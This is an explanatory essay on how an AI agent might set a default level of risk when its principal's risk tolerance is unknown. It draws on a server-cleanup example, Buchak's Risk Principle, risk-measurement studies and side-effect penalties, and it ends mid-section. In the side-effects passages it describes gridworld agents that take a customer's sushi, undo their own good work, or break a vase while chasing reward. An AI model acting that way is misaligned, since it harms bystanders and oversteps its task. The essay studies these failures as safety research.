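# What an AI agent should do when it cannot tell how much risk its principal will accept

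## When neither asking nor inferring settles the acceptable risk

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, moving files or booking travel, with little supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation that assigns the task. Principals usually state a goal and perhaps a few rules, but they rarely say how much risk they will accept. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon gives a date and a budget, but almost never says what chance of a missed connection they would tolerate. The agent still has to choose a flight. Its default is what it does when it has no instruction and no usable evidence about how much risk is acceptable.

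Suppose an agent must restore a reporting server overnight, before a 9 a.m. meeting. The disk is full and the server's owner is asleep. An old directory takes up much of the space, and the agent could delete it, move it elsewhere, or leave it alone and message the owner.

The agent may be unsure of four different things, which call for different remedies. It may not know the facts, such as whether another copy of the directory exists, and searching the backups can help with that. It may be unsure of the goal, such as whether the owner needs the whole server at nine or only one report. It may be unsure of its authority, such as whether it may delete files it did not create, and it can check a policy or a permission setting for that. Suppose the goal is clear, the agent has permission to delete, and a thorough search still leaves a 3% chance that the directory is the only copy of something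 valuable. Whether 3% is too much depends on the fourth unknown, the acceptable risk, which is the chance and size of loss that the owner would accept for the sake of the meeting. The agent can't find that limit on the disk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three linked papers from the research institute Rethink Priorities, describes acceptable risk as an underappreciated part of making agents act as people want.

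### Risk attitudes and expected value

Their example is a choice between two restaurants. Nate and Kate both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the mediocre one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. They agree on what each dinner is worth and on the odds, so neither values nor beliefs explain their different choices. They differ in their risk attitude, which is how much weight each gives to the bad outcome relative to the good one.

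The usual yardstick for such choices is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

If the safe dinner is worth 10 and the better one 25, the gamble has an expected value of 12.5, which is higher than the safe dinner's. A risk-neutral person chooses by expected value alone. A risk-averse person will give up some expected value for more certainty, as Kate does, and a risk-seeking person will give some up for a chance at the best outcome. Many theorists have defended maximising expected value (strictly, expected utility, which measures outcomes by their worth to the chooser) as the rational policy, perhaps the only rational one. But most people would care about the difference between a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 and one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, and this policy treats them alike because both have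 an expected value of 4.5.

The numbers in this version of the server case are invented. A working server at nine is worth 100 to the owner, and a dead one is worth 0.

| Option | What can happen | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the directory | Always works, with a 3% chance of destroying the only copy of something worth 1,000 | 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 70 |
| Move the directory elsewhere | Can be undone; finishes in time with probability 65% | 0.65 × 100 = 65 |
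| Stop and message the owner | Works only if a reply comes, with probability 30% | 0.30 × 100 = 30 |

A risk-neutral owner would prefer deleting the directory to moving it by a margin of 5, but a little caution reverses that preference. Suppose the owner counts each unit of loss *w* times as heavily as a unit of gain. Deleting is then worth 100 − 30*w*, which is less than the 65 from moving once *w* exceeds about 1.17. An owner who minds losses a fifth more than she values gains would therefore want the directory moved, so to serve her well the agent has to know whether her *w* is above or below 1.17.

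The agent can't avoid this by having no risk attitude, because deleting suits only an owner whose *w* is below 1.17, moving suits only one whose *w* is above it, and messaging, at 30, is worse than moving for any *w*. The agent may also already have a risk attitude of its own. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested language models on tasks in navigation, emergency triage and investment, and concludes that some have acquired stable risk dispositions, which may differ from those of the people they work for.

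### Why asking can fail

Asking the owner is the natural choice, but in the server case she will probably not answer in time. In other cases, asking is more trouble than it is worth. An agent tidying a shared drive may face hundreds of small choices in an afternoon, each with a tiny chance of causing a nuisance. If the principal had to decide all of them, she would be better off tidying the drive herself.

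More fundamentally, the principal may have no settled view to report. The owner has probably never considered what chance of losing an archive she would accept for a punctual meeting. If someone wakes her to ask, she will give an answer, but she might give a different one at noon. If the principal is a company, the head of reporting and the person who keeps the archive may well disagree. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent, even one with no preferences of its own, can go wrong because its principal cannot fully articulate hers. In its experiment, an AI agent chose among lotteries on people's behalf, guided either by instructions they had written or by their past choices. Instructions have an advantage if people can state their preferences precisely, but it is doubtful that they can. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that language models tend to overgeneralise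 from instructions, so an agent told to "be careful" about a travel booking could apply the same caution to files.

Asking works to a degree. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which a single question, asking how willing people were to take risks, gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general leanings. SAFE's *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentivization in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, from a German financial research institute, likewise reports that clients' answers to the simple questions most banks ask correspond quite well to the shareholdings those clients report. But both results concern a general leaning or a familiar kind of decision. Even if the server's owner truthfully rated herself five out of ten, the agent would still not know whether her *w* is 1.1 or 1.3.

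### Why inferring can fail

An agent that cannot ask can still guess from evidence. According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), agents that buy things for people rely on prompts, conversation history, past behaviour and any available demographic information. All of these are proxies for the person's preference, which the agent never observes.

Past behaviour looks the most promising because it comes from real decisions, but a log seldom records what someone turned down or why. Suppose the owner has deleted old directories every month without opening them. She may be relaxed about risk, or she may have known that those directories were worthless. Only the first explanation supports deleting a directory whose contents nobody remembers. Using population averages avoids having to infer her attitude from her log alone, but it treats her as a typical member of some group.

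Attitudes to risk also vary with the subject. Someone can routinely get to the airport at the last minute and still be timid about a pension. In the German survey, people's self-rated willingness to take risks in different areas of life correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. An agent can therefore learn something from how its principal drives or invests, but it could still easily be wrong about how much risk she will accept with her archives.

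Training a model to have a particular risk attitude does not settle how much risk its principal will accept. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes one way to do this training. A target utility function, which is a formula for how much each outcome is worth to someone, is used to pick the answers to a set of risky choices, and the model learns to choose the same way. But the target comes from surveying the person or company that will use the model, so if the survey gets their attitude wrong, the model will learn the wrong attitude.

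### What happens when researchers measure it

Economists and psychologists have spent decades trying to measure risk attitudes under better conditions than an agent will have. The best-known instrument, from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), is a menu of ten choices between two lotteries, given mostly to students at three American universities. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options, starting at 10% in the first row and rising by 10 percentage points per row to 100% in the last. Anyone who maximises expected value chooses A four times and then switches to B, because B's average payoff first exceeds A's in the fifth row, by about 18 cents. People who switch later are risk-averse, and those who switch earlier are risk-loving.

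The participants went through the menu with these prizes, then again with every prize multiplied by twenty. Depending on the session, they made the choices with the larger prizes for real cash, hypothetically, or both.

| | Small prizes, real money | 20 times larger, hypothetical | 20 times larger, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-loving | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| Risk-neutral | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| Risk-averse | 66% | 56% | 81% |

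Most people were risk-averse throughout, and became more so as the real stakes grew. An agent that knew only this would guess that the server's owner is risk-averse and would move the directory rather than delete it. But those lotteries offered only gains, and the owner risks a loss. When Laury and Holt ran lotteries that included losses, most people playing for cash were risk-averse over gains and roughly risk-neutral over losses. Taken at face value, that result favours deletion, so two experiments by the same pair of economists point in opposite directions. It would be rash to settle the server case by either finding, since losing an archive is different from losing a few dollars in a laboratory.

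The table also provides evidence on whether people can say in advance what risk they would accept. Of the 93 people who made the larger choices both hypothetically and for cash, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 did not change and 7 were less cautious. Harrison and colleagues objected that the large cash round came after the others, so practice in the earlier rounds might have exaggerated the effect. In a 2005 sequel to *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury therefore tested new groups who each saw only one version of the menu. When the prizes were twenty times larger, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money and from 5.6 to 5.7 with imaginary money. In their third paper, Clatterbuck and colleagues rely on the 2002 result to argue that hypothetical choices predict real ones poorly, and they advise developers against calibrating agents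 on hypothetical choices.

Other studies have not found this gap between real and hypothetical choices. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of monetary incentives in risk preference elicitation experiments*, tested private investors, professional investors and students on four standard tasks and found no significant difference between those who played for money and those who didn't. Branas Garza, Estepa and colleagues, in *To pay or not to pay*, used a shortened Holt and Laury menu in a study spanning Honduras, Nigeria and Spain, and payment made no difference in the field either. The size of the prizes may partly explain these results, since real and hypothetical choices in the 2005 data also look nearly the same at the smallest prizes. If so, a principal's answer to a hypothetical question is least reliable when the stakes are high. But the point is contested, and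 the case against measuring risk attitudes doesn't depend on it.

A more serious problem is that different methods of measuring risk preference give different answers about the same person. Holt and Laury describe earlier experiments in which people looked risk-averse when they named a price to buy a lottery and risk-seeking when they named a price to sell one. Their later review, which Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changes with the method. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference and data from 579,114 respondents, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between measures. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a common rule of thumb that measures meant to capture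 the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or higher. At 0.17, scores on one measure account for about 3% of the variation in another.

Bagaïni and colleagues also estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. It was 0.61 for self-ratings of willingness to take risks but only 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. This kind of noise accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures matched, so it explains little of their weak agreement. The measures may reflect different things, and a person may not have a single level of risk tolerance for an agent to find.

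This fits the modest recommendation of Clatterbuck and colleagues, which is to ask users one general question on a scale from 0 to 10, sort them into five broad classes, and refine the classification within each area of life as evidence comes in. That could keep an agent from treating a risk-taker like a cautious person. But the agent still won't know whether the sleeping owner is above or below 1.17, and it has to act before the meeting at nine.

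### Five views of the default

There are five main views of what the agent should do then. The first is that it should assume its principal is cautious and take only the risks a cautious person would accept. The second is that it should start with actions that can be undone and change as little as possible while taking them. The third is that it should stop and escalate the decision to someone with the authority to make it. The fourth is that it should act on its best estimate of what the principal would choose, taking into account their attitude to risk. The fifth is that the agent shouldn't be settling the matter at all, because its developers and deployers should have set the limits beforehand. This last view comes more easily to people who think of an agent as an off-the-shelf tool than to those who think of it as its user's proxy.

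## The view that the agent should assume a cautious principal

People also take risks for one another without knowing how much risk the other person would accept, as when a doctor has to treat an unconscious stranger. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) argues in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* that we should then assume the other person has the most cautious attitude to risk that a reasonable person could hold, unless we know their actual attitude, in which case we should use that. She calls this the Risk Principle. An AI agent that followed it would treat the server's sleeping owner as a very cautious person until it learned otherwise.

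### Buchak's reasons

In Buchak's example, an acquaintance has moderate shoulder pain and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him, because "you can't subject him to a risk you're not sure he would take". If you applied heat, you would be open to criticism even if he turned out to have a spasm, and even if he would have chosen heat himself. However, if a pulled muscle were incredibly unlikely, you should apply heat.

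Buchak contrasts this with uncertainty about tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, learning that most people prefer chocolate is a reason to pick chocolate. But learning that most people would take a risk is not a strong enough reason to take it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse. So Holt and Laury's finding that most people are risk-averse, which seemed to be evidence about the server's owner, matters less on this view, because Buchak would want the agent to be cautious even if most people were bold.

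Her explanation is that a person who ends up worse off than he might have been is owed a justification, and the worse his outcome, the stronger it must be. If you apply ice and the problem turns out to be a spasm, you have denied him a chance of relief, but you can reply that heat might have left him in intense pain. If you apply heat and the problem turns out to be a pulled muscle, it sounds irresponsible to reply that it might have been a spasm and that ice would have given up the chance of relief. Imposing a risk on someone therefore differs from denying them a chance because of how bad the outcome is, not because of whether you acted or held back. So an agent that leaves the server dead by doing nothing also owes its owner a justification.

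Buchak uses the same reasoning to set the default at the level of caution of the most cautious reasonable person. Some people would need less justification for a bad outcome than this default supplies, but nobody could reasonably need more, so no reasonable person could reject the resulting choice as too risky.

### How a cautious attitude scores the server case

Buchak measures risk attitudes with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. For an option with two possible outcomes, it starts from the worse outcome and adds part of the improvement that the better one would bring:

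REU = worse value + r(p) × (better value − worse value)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r is the person's risk function, which turns that probability into a weight. An impossible improvement gets a weight of 0, a certain one gets 1, and a more likely improvement never gets less weight than a less likely one. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person gives an uncertain improvement a weight lower than its probability. One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25.

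In the server case, deleting the directory ends in 100 with a probability of 97% and otherwise in 100 − 1,000 = −900, while moving it and messaging the owner each end in 100 or 0. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Delete: −900 + 0.97² × 1,000 = 40.9
- Move: 0 + 0.65² × 100 = 42.25
- Message: 0 + 0.30² × 100 = 9

The table compares these with the scores for a risk-neutral owner and for a bold one, whose risk function, r(p) = √p, is another of Buchak's examples.

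| Option | Bold, r(p) = √p | Risk-neutral, r(p) = p | Cautious, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the directory | 84.9 | 70 | 40.9 |
| Move it elsewhere | 80.6 | 65 | 42.25 |
| Stop and message the owner | 54.8 | 30 | 9 |

Caution reverses the ranking of deleting and moving, but only narrowly. The reversal requires more caution than it did with the simple loss weight *w*, which penalised only the loss of the archive. Buchak's formula also discounts moving the directory, because moving carries a 35% chance of a dead server.

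Stopping to send a message ranks last in every column, so a cautious attitude doesn't justify inaction in this case. Moving and messaging can each end only in 100 or 0, and moving is more likely to end in 100, so anyone who prefers a better chance of the benefit would want the agent to move rather than message. The ranking would change if a reply were more likely than a successful move, but that depends on how likely the owner is to be awake, not on her attitude to risk.

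An agent could defend stopping only by using maximin, a rule that compares options by their worst case alone. The worst case is 0 for both moving and messaging, so maximin ranks them equally. Buchak rejects maximin as a default because people in fairly good outcomes are also owed some justification if another choice would have left them better off. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), she likewise offers an alternative to the Precautionary Principle that takes account of the downsides of precautions.

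The formula extends to options with more outcomes by adding each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak's example is someone with a dull, stable job worth 4 who might join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job, but with r(p) = p² its REU is only 3.10:

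1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

The cautious person in this example cares more about what happens if things go badly, but she has no special dislike of risk itself. Buchak argues that her approach is as rational as averaging the possible outcomes, because values and probabilities alone can't determine how to combine those outcomes into one score. Theorists who reject that claim could still accept the Risk Principle without the formula, because there are other ways to represent a cautious person.

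### Thoma's three positions on choosing for others

The philosopher Johanna Thoma compares Buchak's principle with its rivals in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). She imagines a patient who must either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing eighteen. The gamble costs 1.8 years on average, so a risk-neutral patient would take it, but a cautious patient could reasonably prefer the certain loss. If someone else has to decide, Thoma sees three main positions:

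- **Permissive:** the chooser may use any rationally permissible risk attitude, including their own.
- **Required:** there is one particular attitude that the chooser must use, whatever the patient's attitude is.
- **Deferential:** the chooser must use the patient's attitude, or their best guess at it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

Buchak holds that someone choosing for a patient should defer to the patient's attitude to risk if they know it and be cautious if they don't. She rejects the permissive position in both cases. That position would let an AI agent gamble with the owner's archive according to whatever attitude to risk its training happened to produce.

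It is harder to choose between requiring caution and letting the agent act on its best guess. Suppose the agent knows that the owner deletes old directories every month, and so thinks it somewhat more likely than not that she is relaxed about risk. On Thoma's deferential position, it should act on that guess, but on the Risk Principle it should remain cautious because it does not know her attitude. Buchak leaves open whether the chooser must know the person's attitude in general, in that area of life, or towards the choice at hand. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) quotes looser wording from her climate article, on which a chooser needs only "some reason to think" that the person would take the gamble. If a few months of deletions count as some reason, the Risk Principle may require much less caution than it first appears.

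Buchak also appeals to what people already accept about choosing for others, but the evidence is mixed. Thoma cites a 2020 meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found that whether people choose more or less cautiously for others than for themselves depends on the context. People's choices for others also don't closely match their predictions of what those others would choose. This doesn't refute Buchak, because people may often fail to follow a norm they accept, but it does make her norm look less like common sense.

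### What "within reason" means

This view depends on how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak says that someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident may be consistent but is unreasonable, because she gives too little weight to everything she misses. Buchak concedes that nobody can draw the line precisely, but in the climate article she puts the limit close to caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The function r(p) = p² gives the worse half three times the weight of the better half.

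Even this figure doesn't settle the server case, because two risk functions can both give the worse half five times the weight and still rank moving and deleting the directory differently. With r(p) = p^2.58, a steeper version of the squared function, moving scores 32.8 and deleting scores 24.3. With a function that spreads the weight evenly within each half, deleting scores 50 and moving scores 41.7, because the lost archive and the failed move both fall in the worse half and the function enlarges both penalties by the same proportion. The choice depends on how much extra weight goes to the worst 3% of possibilities, which a rule about halves doesn't specify.

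Under Buchak's formal definition, the default gives each probability the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude would give it. If both functions are reasonable, the default follows the steeper one, and the agent should move the directory. But someone must first decide whether the steeper one is reasonable. Among functions of the form p^k, moving beats deleting only when the worse half gets more than about 2.6 times the weight of the better half. A developer who set the highest reasonable ratio at 2.5 would get an agent that deletes the directory, and one who set it at 3 would get an agent that moves it.

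Buchak can reply that the limits of reasonable belief are vague too, and that people still manage to reject unreasonable beliefs. The vagueness also matters less than the server case suggests, because that case's numbers were chosen to make the options close. Both a risk-neutral owner and one with the steeper function would want the directory deleted if the chance of destroying something valuable were below about 2.7%, and moved if it were above 3.5%. Between those figures, the agent needs a sharper limit than Buchak supplies, and it also needs to be confident that the chance it estimates at 3% isn't really 2%.

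She also says in her 2017 article that one might defend a less extreme but still cautious version of the principle. In the abstract of a conference talk, Buchak (2026) presents a general schema for taking risks for others and several ways to fill it in, including her preferred view.

### Whether caution is fair to bold principals

A bold owner might complain that the agent treated her as timid. She might say that a 35% chance of a dead server is too much risk to take on to avoid a 3% chance of losing an archive, and that nobody asked whether she wanted that trade. If she is risk-neutral, moving the directory lowers her expected value by 5 units. These losses could add up if the agent makes many such choices.

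On one account that Mogensen discusses, acting paternalistically means acting for someone's sake without treating her will as authoritative. An agent that knew the owner was bold and still moved the directory out of caution would fit that description. The Risk Principle forbids this, since it requires the agent to act on her attitude to risk once that attitude is known. The charge of paternalism is weaker when the agent doesn't know her attitude, because it is not overriding a wish she has expressed. She can also change the default by telling the agent she is willing to take more risk. This answer is less convincing if she has never thought about how much risk she would accept, or if the agent misapplies what she says.

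The complaint still raises a doubt about why the default should favour cautious people over bold ones. Thoma says the 2017 article does not elaborate on what justifies this asymmetry. That seems too harsh, because Buchak tries to justify it with the exchange about heat and ice. But the exchange may not persuade someone who doesn't already share her intuition. A bold patient could accept "it might have been a spasm" as a good reason for having applied heat. Buchak can reply that it becomes a good reason once you know he is bold, and that without this knowledge you should have an answer ready for the person who could most reasonably complain.

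Thoma also considers a later argument by Buchak, which treats the possible outcomes as different future selves and gives priority to the worst-off self. Buchak wants the chooser to defer to a person who is known to be bold. But if fairness between possible selves justifies caution, it is unclear why it should stop doing so once the chooser learns that the person is bold.

A deeper difficulty is whether anyone should defer to risk attitudes at all. On Buchak's theory, risk attitudes describe how a person pursues the things she ultimately values, and are not themselves among those things. Suppose the owner is cautious, and the agent deletes the directory and nothing goes wrong. She has a working server and has lost nothing she cares about, so it is hard to say that the agent failed to promote her good. Thoma therefore thinks that deference, on this understanding of risk attitudes, would need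 to rest on something like respect for autonomy, and she doubts that this is enough. A cautious person might be happy for someone acting on her behalf to take more risk than she would. If Thoma is right about that, an agent that can ask should ask how much risk it may take for the owner, rather than how much risk she takes herself.

Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, challenges the cautious default. She argues that one may sometimes choose a riskier option for someone else even though it has a lower expected value, and that this is easier to justify when the person is vulnerable and all the options are bad. According to Thoma, Hecht's argument depends on whether the gamble could lift someone to a minimally decent life. Jonker, whom Thoma also cites, thinks instead that vulnerability makes the case for caution especially strong.

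Part of Hecht's point is compatible with Buchak's view. If the agent had no way to move the directory, the cautious scores would be 40.9 for deleting it and 9 for sending a message, so a cautious agent would delete it. Hecht and Buchak disagree about gambles that are worse than the alternatives even on average, but that the person might still want because they offer her only way out. The Risk Principle rules those out unless the chooser has learned that the person would take them.

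### When the choice affects several people

The Risk Principle covers choices made for one individual, but an agent working for a company will often affect several people. Suppose the owner needs the server for her meeting, but the archive belongs to a colleague. The agent knows the owner is risk-neutral. It knows nothing about the colleague's attitude to risk, so it assumes he is cautious, with r(p) = p². It could combine their interests in two ways.

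The agent could score the options for each person separately and add the results. Deleting the directory gives the owner a guaranteed 100 and the colleague −59.1, for a total of 40.9. Moving it gives the owner 65 and the colleague 0, for a total of 65, so the agent should move it.

The agent could instead blend the two attitudes into a single risk function and apply it to their combined gains and losses. With an equal blend, deleting scores 55.5 and moving scores 53.6, so the agent should delete the directory. According to Mogensen, Richard Pettigrew recommends blending but would give more weight to the more cautious people. In this example, moving scores higher only if the colleague's attitude gets more than about 79% of the weight.

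Blending people's attitudes to risk makes the colleague bear a risk partly because the owner is comfortable with risk. Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes favours scoring each person separately. His own example is a lottery with a hundred tickets, in which two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, are equally cautious.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
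| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F, which guarantees Afryea $1 million and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F pay the same two sums and differ only in who gets which. A method that first adds up everyone's welfare therefore ranks the two gambles equally, and would let the agent choose E even though both people prefer F. Pettigrew replies that the chooser has to justify to the people affected only the choice of risk function, not each decision that follows from it. Mogensen doubts that Afryea and Beom-seok would accept this, and it is hard to see why they should.

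A drawback of scoring each person separately is that the agent must prefer F, even though E is equally good on every ticket by any impartial count of welfare. The agent would then be concerned with something besides how well things turn out, and Mogensen accepts that such a policy is inconsistent with consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters morally. Buchak could accept this too, since she defends the Risk Principle by asking what a chooser can justify to each person.

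### Objections to Buchak's theory of distribution

Most of Buchak's 2017 article is about how society should distribute benefits and burdens, and some of the published criticism applies only to that topic. She uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose this distribution without knowing who they will be. If they treat the choice as a gamble and follow the Risk Principle, they will give more weight to the interests of the worse off.

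In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) shows that this method goes wrong when society must choose between policies with uncertain results. In his example, two states of the world are equally likely, and two people, Cat and Dan, share a cautious attitude equivalent to r(p) = p². The numbers are their welfare levels.

| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Score from behind the veil |
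|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 30 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 30 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 |

An observer behind the veil, who doesn't know who she is, judges policy F best. But by the theory's own standard, C leads to a better distribution than F in both states, and Cat and Dan both prefer E to F. These conflicts arise because the observer treats four different people's positions as four possible outcomes for one person.

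An agent choosing for the server's owner knows whose interests are at stake, so this objection doesn't affect the Risk Principle. Nebel's more general result does affect agents that serve groups. He shows that even when everyone has the same non-neutral risk attitude, respecting their unanimous preferences can conflict with choosing what is better in every state. This is the same kind of conflict that Afryea and Beom-seok create, and assuming everyone is equally cautious doesn't remove it.

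Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to a different step, Buchak's assumption that the people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone in society. He argues that using this assumption requires them to know how many people each social class would contain under each principle of justice, which they cannot properly know. He explicitly sets aside both REU and the Risk Principle. His objection could succeed without affecting the server case, where the 3% comes from the agent's search for other copies and the agent already knows whose server it is.

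## The view that the agent should do first what can be undone and change as little as possible

Buchak's default requires someone to decide how cautious a reasonable person can be. An agent can sometimes avoid that decision by choosing a step that the owner can reverse in the morning. Deleting a directory would make the choice for her, but if the agent moves it to another disk, she can look through the files later and keep or delete them according to her own attitude to risk.

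The argument is strongest when the reversible step doesn't hinder the task. If moving the directory were certain to finish in time, the owner would be sure of a working server, whereas deleting it would still put her archive at risk. She would want it moved however much risk she was willing to accept, so the agent wouldn't need to know *w* or anything else about her attitude to risk.

In the case as described, though, the move may not finish in time, and getting her directory back would not make up for the meeting the owner lost. An agent that moves the directory still takes a risk for her, and whether she would accept it depends on her attitude to risk.

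Even so, a risk-neutral owner has only a weak reason to prefer deletion. If *q* is the chance that the directory is the only copy of something valuable, deleting and moving are equally good when

100 − 1,000*q* = 65, so *q* = 3.5%

The agent's estimate is 3%. If the true chance is 4%, deleting is worth only 60, and even a risk-neutral owner would want the directory moved. An agent could easily underestimate the chance by that much, for instance by counting a corrupted backup as a second copy. The true chance could also be 2%, which would make deleting worth 80. The break-even point therefore doesn't prove that moving is better, but an agent that deletes the directory because its owner is risk-neutral is also relying on its estimate being no more than half a percentage point too low.

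### Option value

When the agent moves the directory, part of what the owner keeps is what economists call option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner deciding whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future, although they will learn more over time. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should give preservation extra credit, because the land can still be developed later if it turns out to be worth little in its wild state, but development can't be undone if the land turns out to be precious. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea.

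This extra credit is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the agent has a chance to learn more. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk, so the agent has a reason to keep the directory even if the owner is risk-neutral.

Suppose that storing the moved directory indefinitely would cost the owner 10, which the earlier table left out. If she could never find out whether it held the only copy of anything valuable, she would pay the 10, because deleting it would carry an expected loss of 30. If she can check in the morning, she will delete it in 97% of cases and pay the 10 in the other 3%, for an expected cost of 0.3. Being able to check is therefore worth 9.7 to her, and she loses that if the agent deletes the directory overnight.

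With the storage cost included, this makes moving the directory worth 64.7 instead of 55, which is still less than the 70 from deleting it. If the agent could learn tonight, before acting, whether the directory mattered, the expected value would rise from 70 to about 99. *Information and the concept of option value* shows more generally that this kind of option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision. The agent therefore has good reason to search the backups first, since reading them changes nothing.

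The order of the steps matters too. In the server table, the agent must commit to one plan because restoring the server takes the rest of the night once there is space. If restoring it were quick, the agent could start moving the directory, check at 8 a.m. whether the move would finish, and delete the directory only if it wouldn't. An agent that deleted the directory first could not then try moving it. Moving first would have an expected value of 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × 70 = 89.5, well above either moving or deleting alone. With the cautious function r(p) = p², it would score 79.1, almost twice as much as either.

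However, an option is worth nothing if nobody uses it. If the agent moves the directory to a disk that the owner never opens and doesn't tell her, she learns nothing, and the files survive only until someone wipes that disk. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another. An owner who needs a working server at nine and can't accept one at noon instead is in a similar position.

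### Relative reachability

The advice to change as little as possible has a separate history in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. If the reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the program may learn to knock over a vase in its way. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change the task didn't require. Designers can't list every object a program should leave alone, so researchers looked for a general penalty for side effects.

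Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here *d* measures how far the world has departed from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized. A ban on irreversible actions would be simpler, but it would stop a robot from making an omelette, because breaking eggs is irreversible. A penalty lets the robot break eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

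Their measure of departure is relative reachability:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s and 0 if it can never get there. In the discounted version, it also falls slightly with each step needed. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachable futures. It is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, whereas a simpler penalty based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline would not be.

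Choosing the baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues set in a sushi restaurant, an agent took a dish off the conveyor belt because a customer was about to eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent has an incentive to undo its own good work. In another test, an agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke, then put the vase back because it would have broken in the baseline. To avoid both problems, the researchers used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment and follows both paths forward to catch delayed effects.

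The researchers tested the penalties in gridworlds, small simulated worlds laid out like a board. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

| Test | Baseline: starting state | Baseline: never acting | Baseline: not acting at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the customer's sushi alone | Fails | Passes | Passes |
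| Save the vase and don't put it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Move a box without trapping it in a corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent with no penalty always trapped the box but did well on the other two tests, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. The researchers also picked the best of eight β values for each test using a measure of true performance that the agent never saw, and a designer who doesn't know what the principal wants has no such measure.

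### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after acting with how well it could pursue the same goal after doing nothing for one step:

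penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(action) − Qₙ(nothing)|

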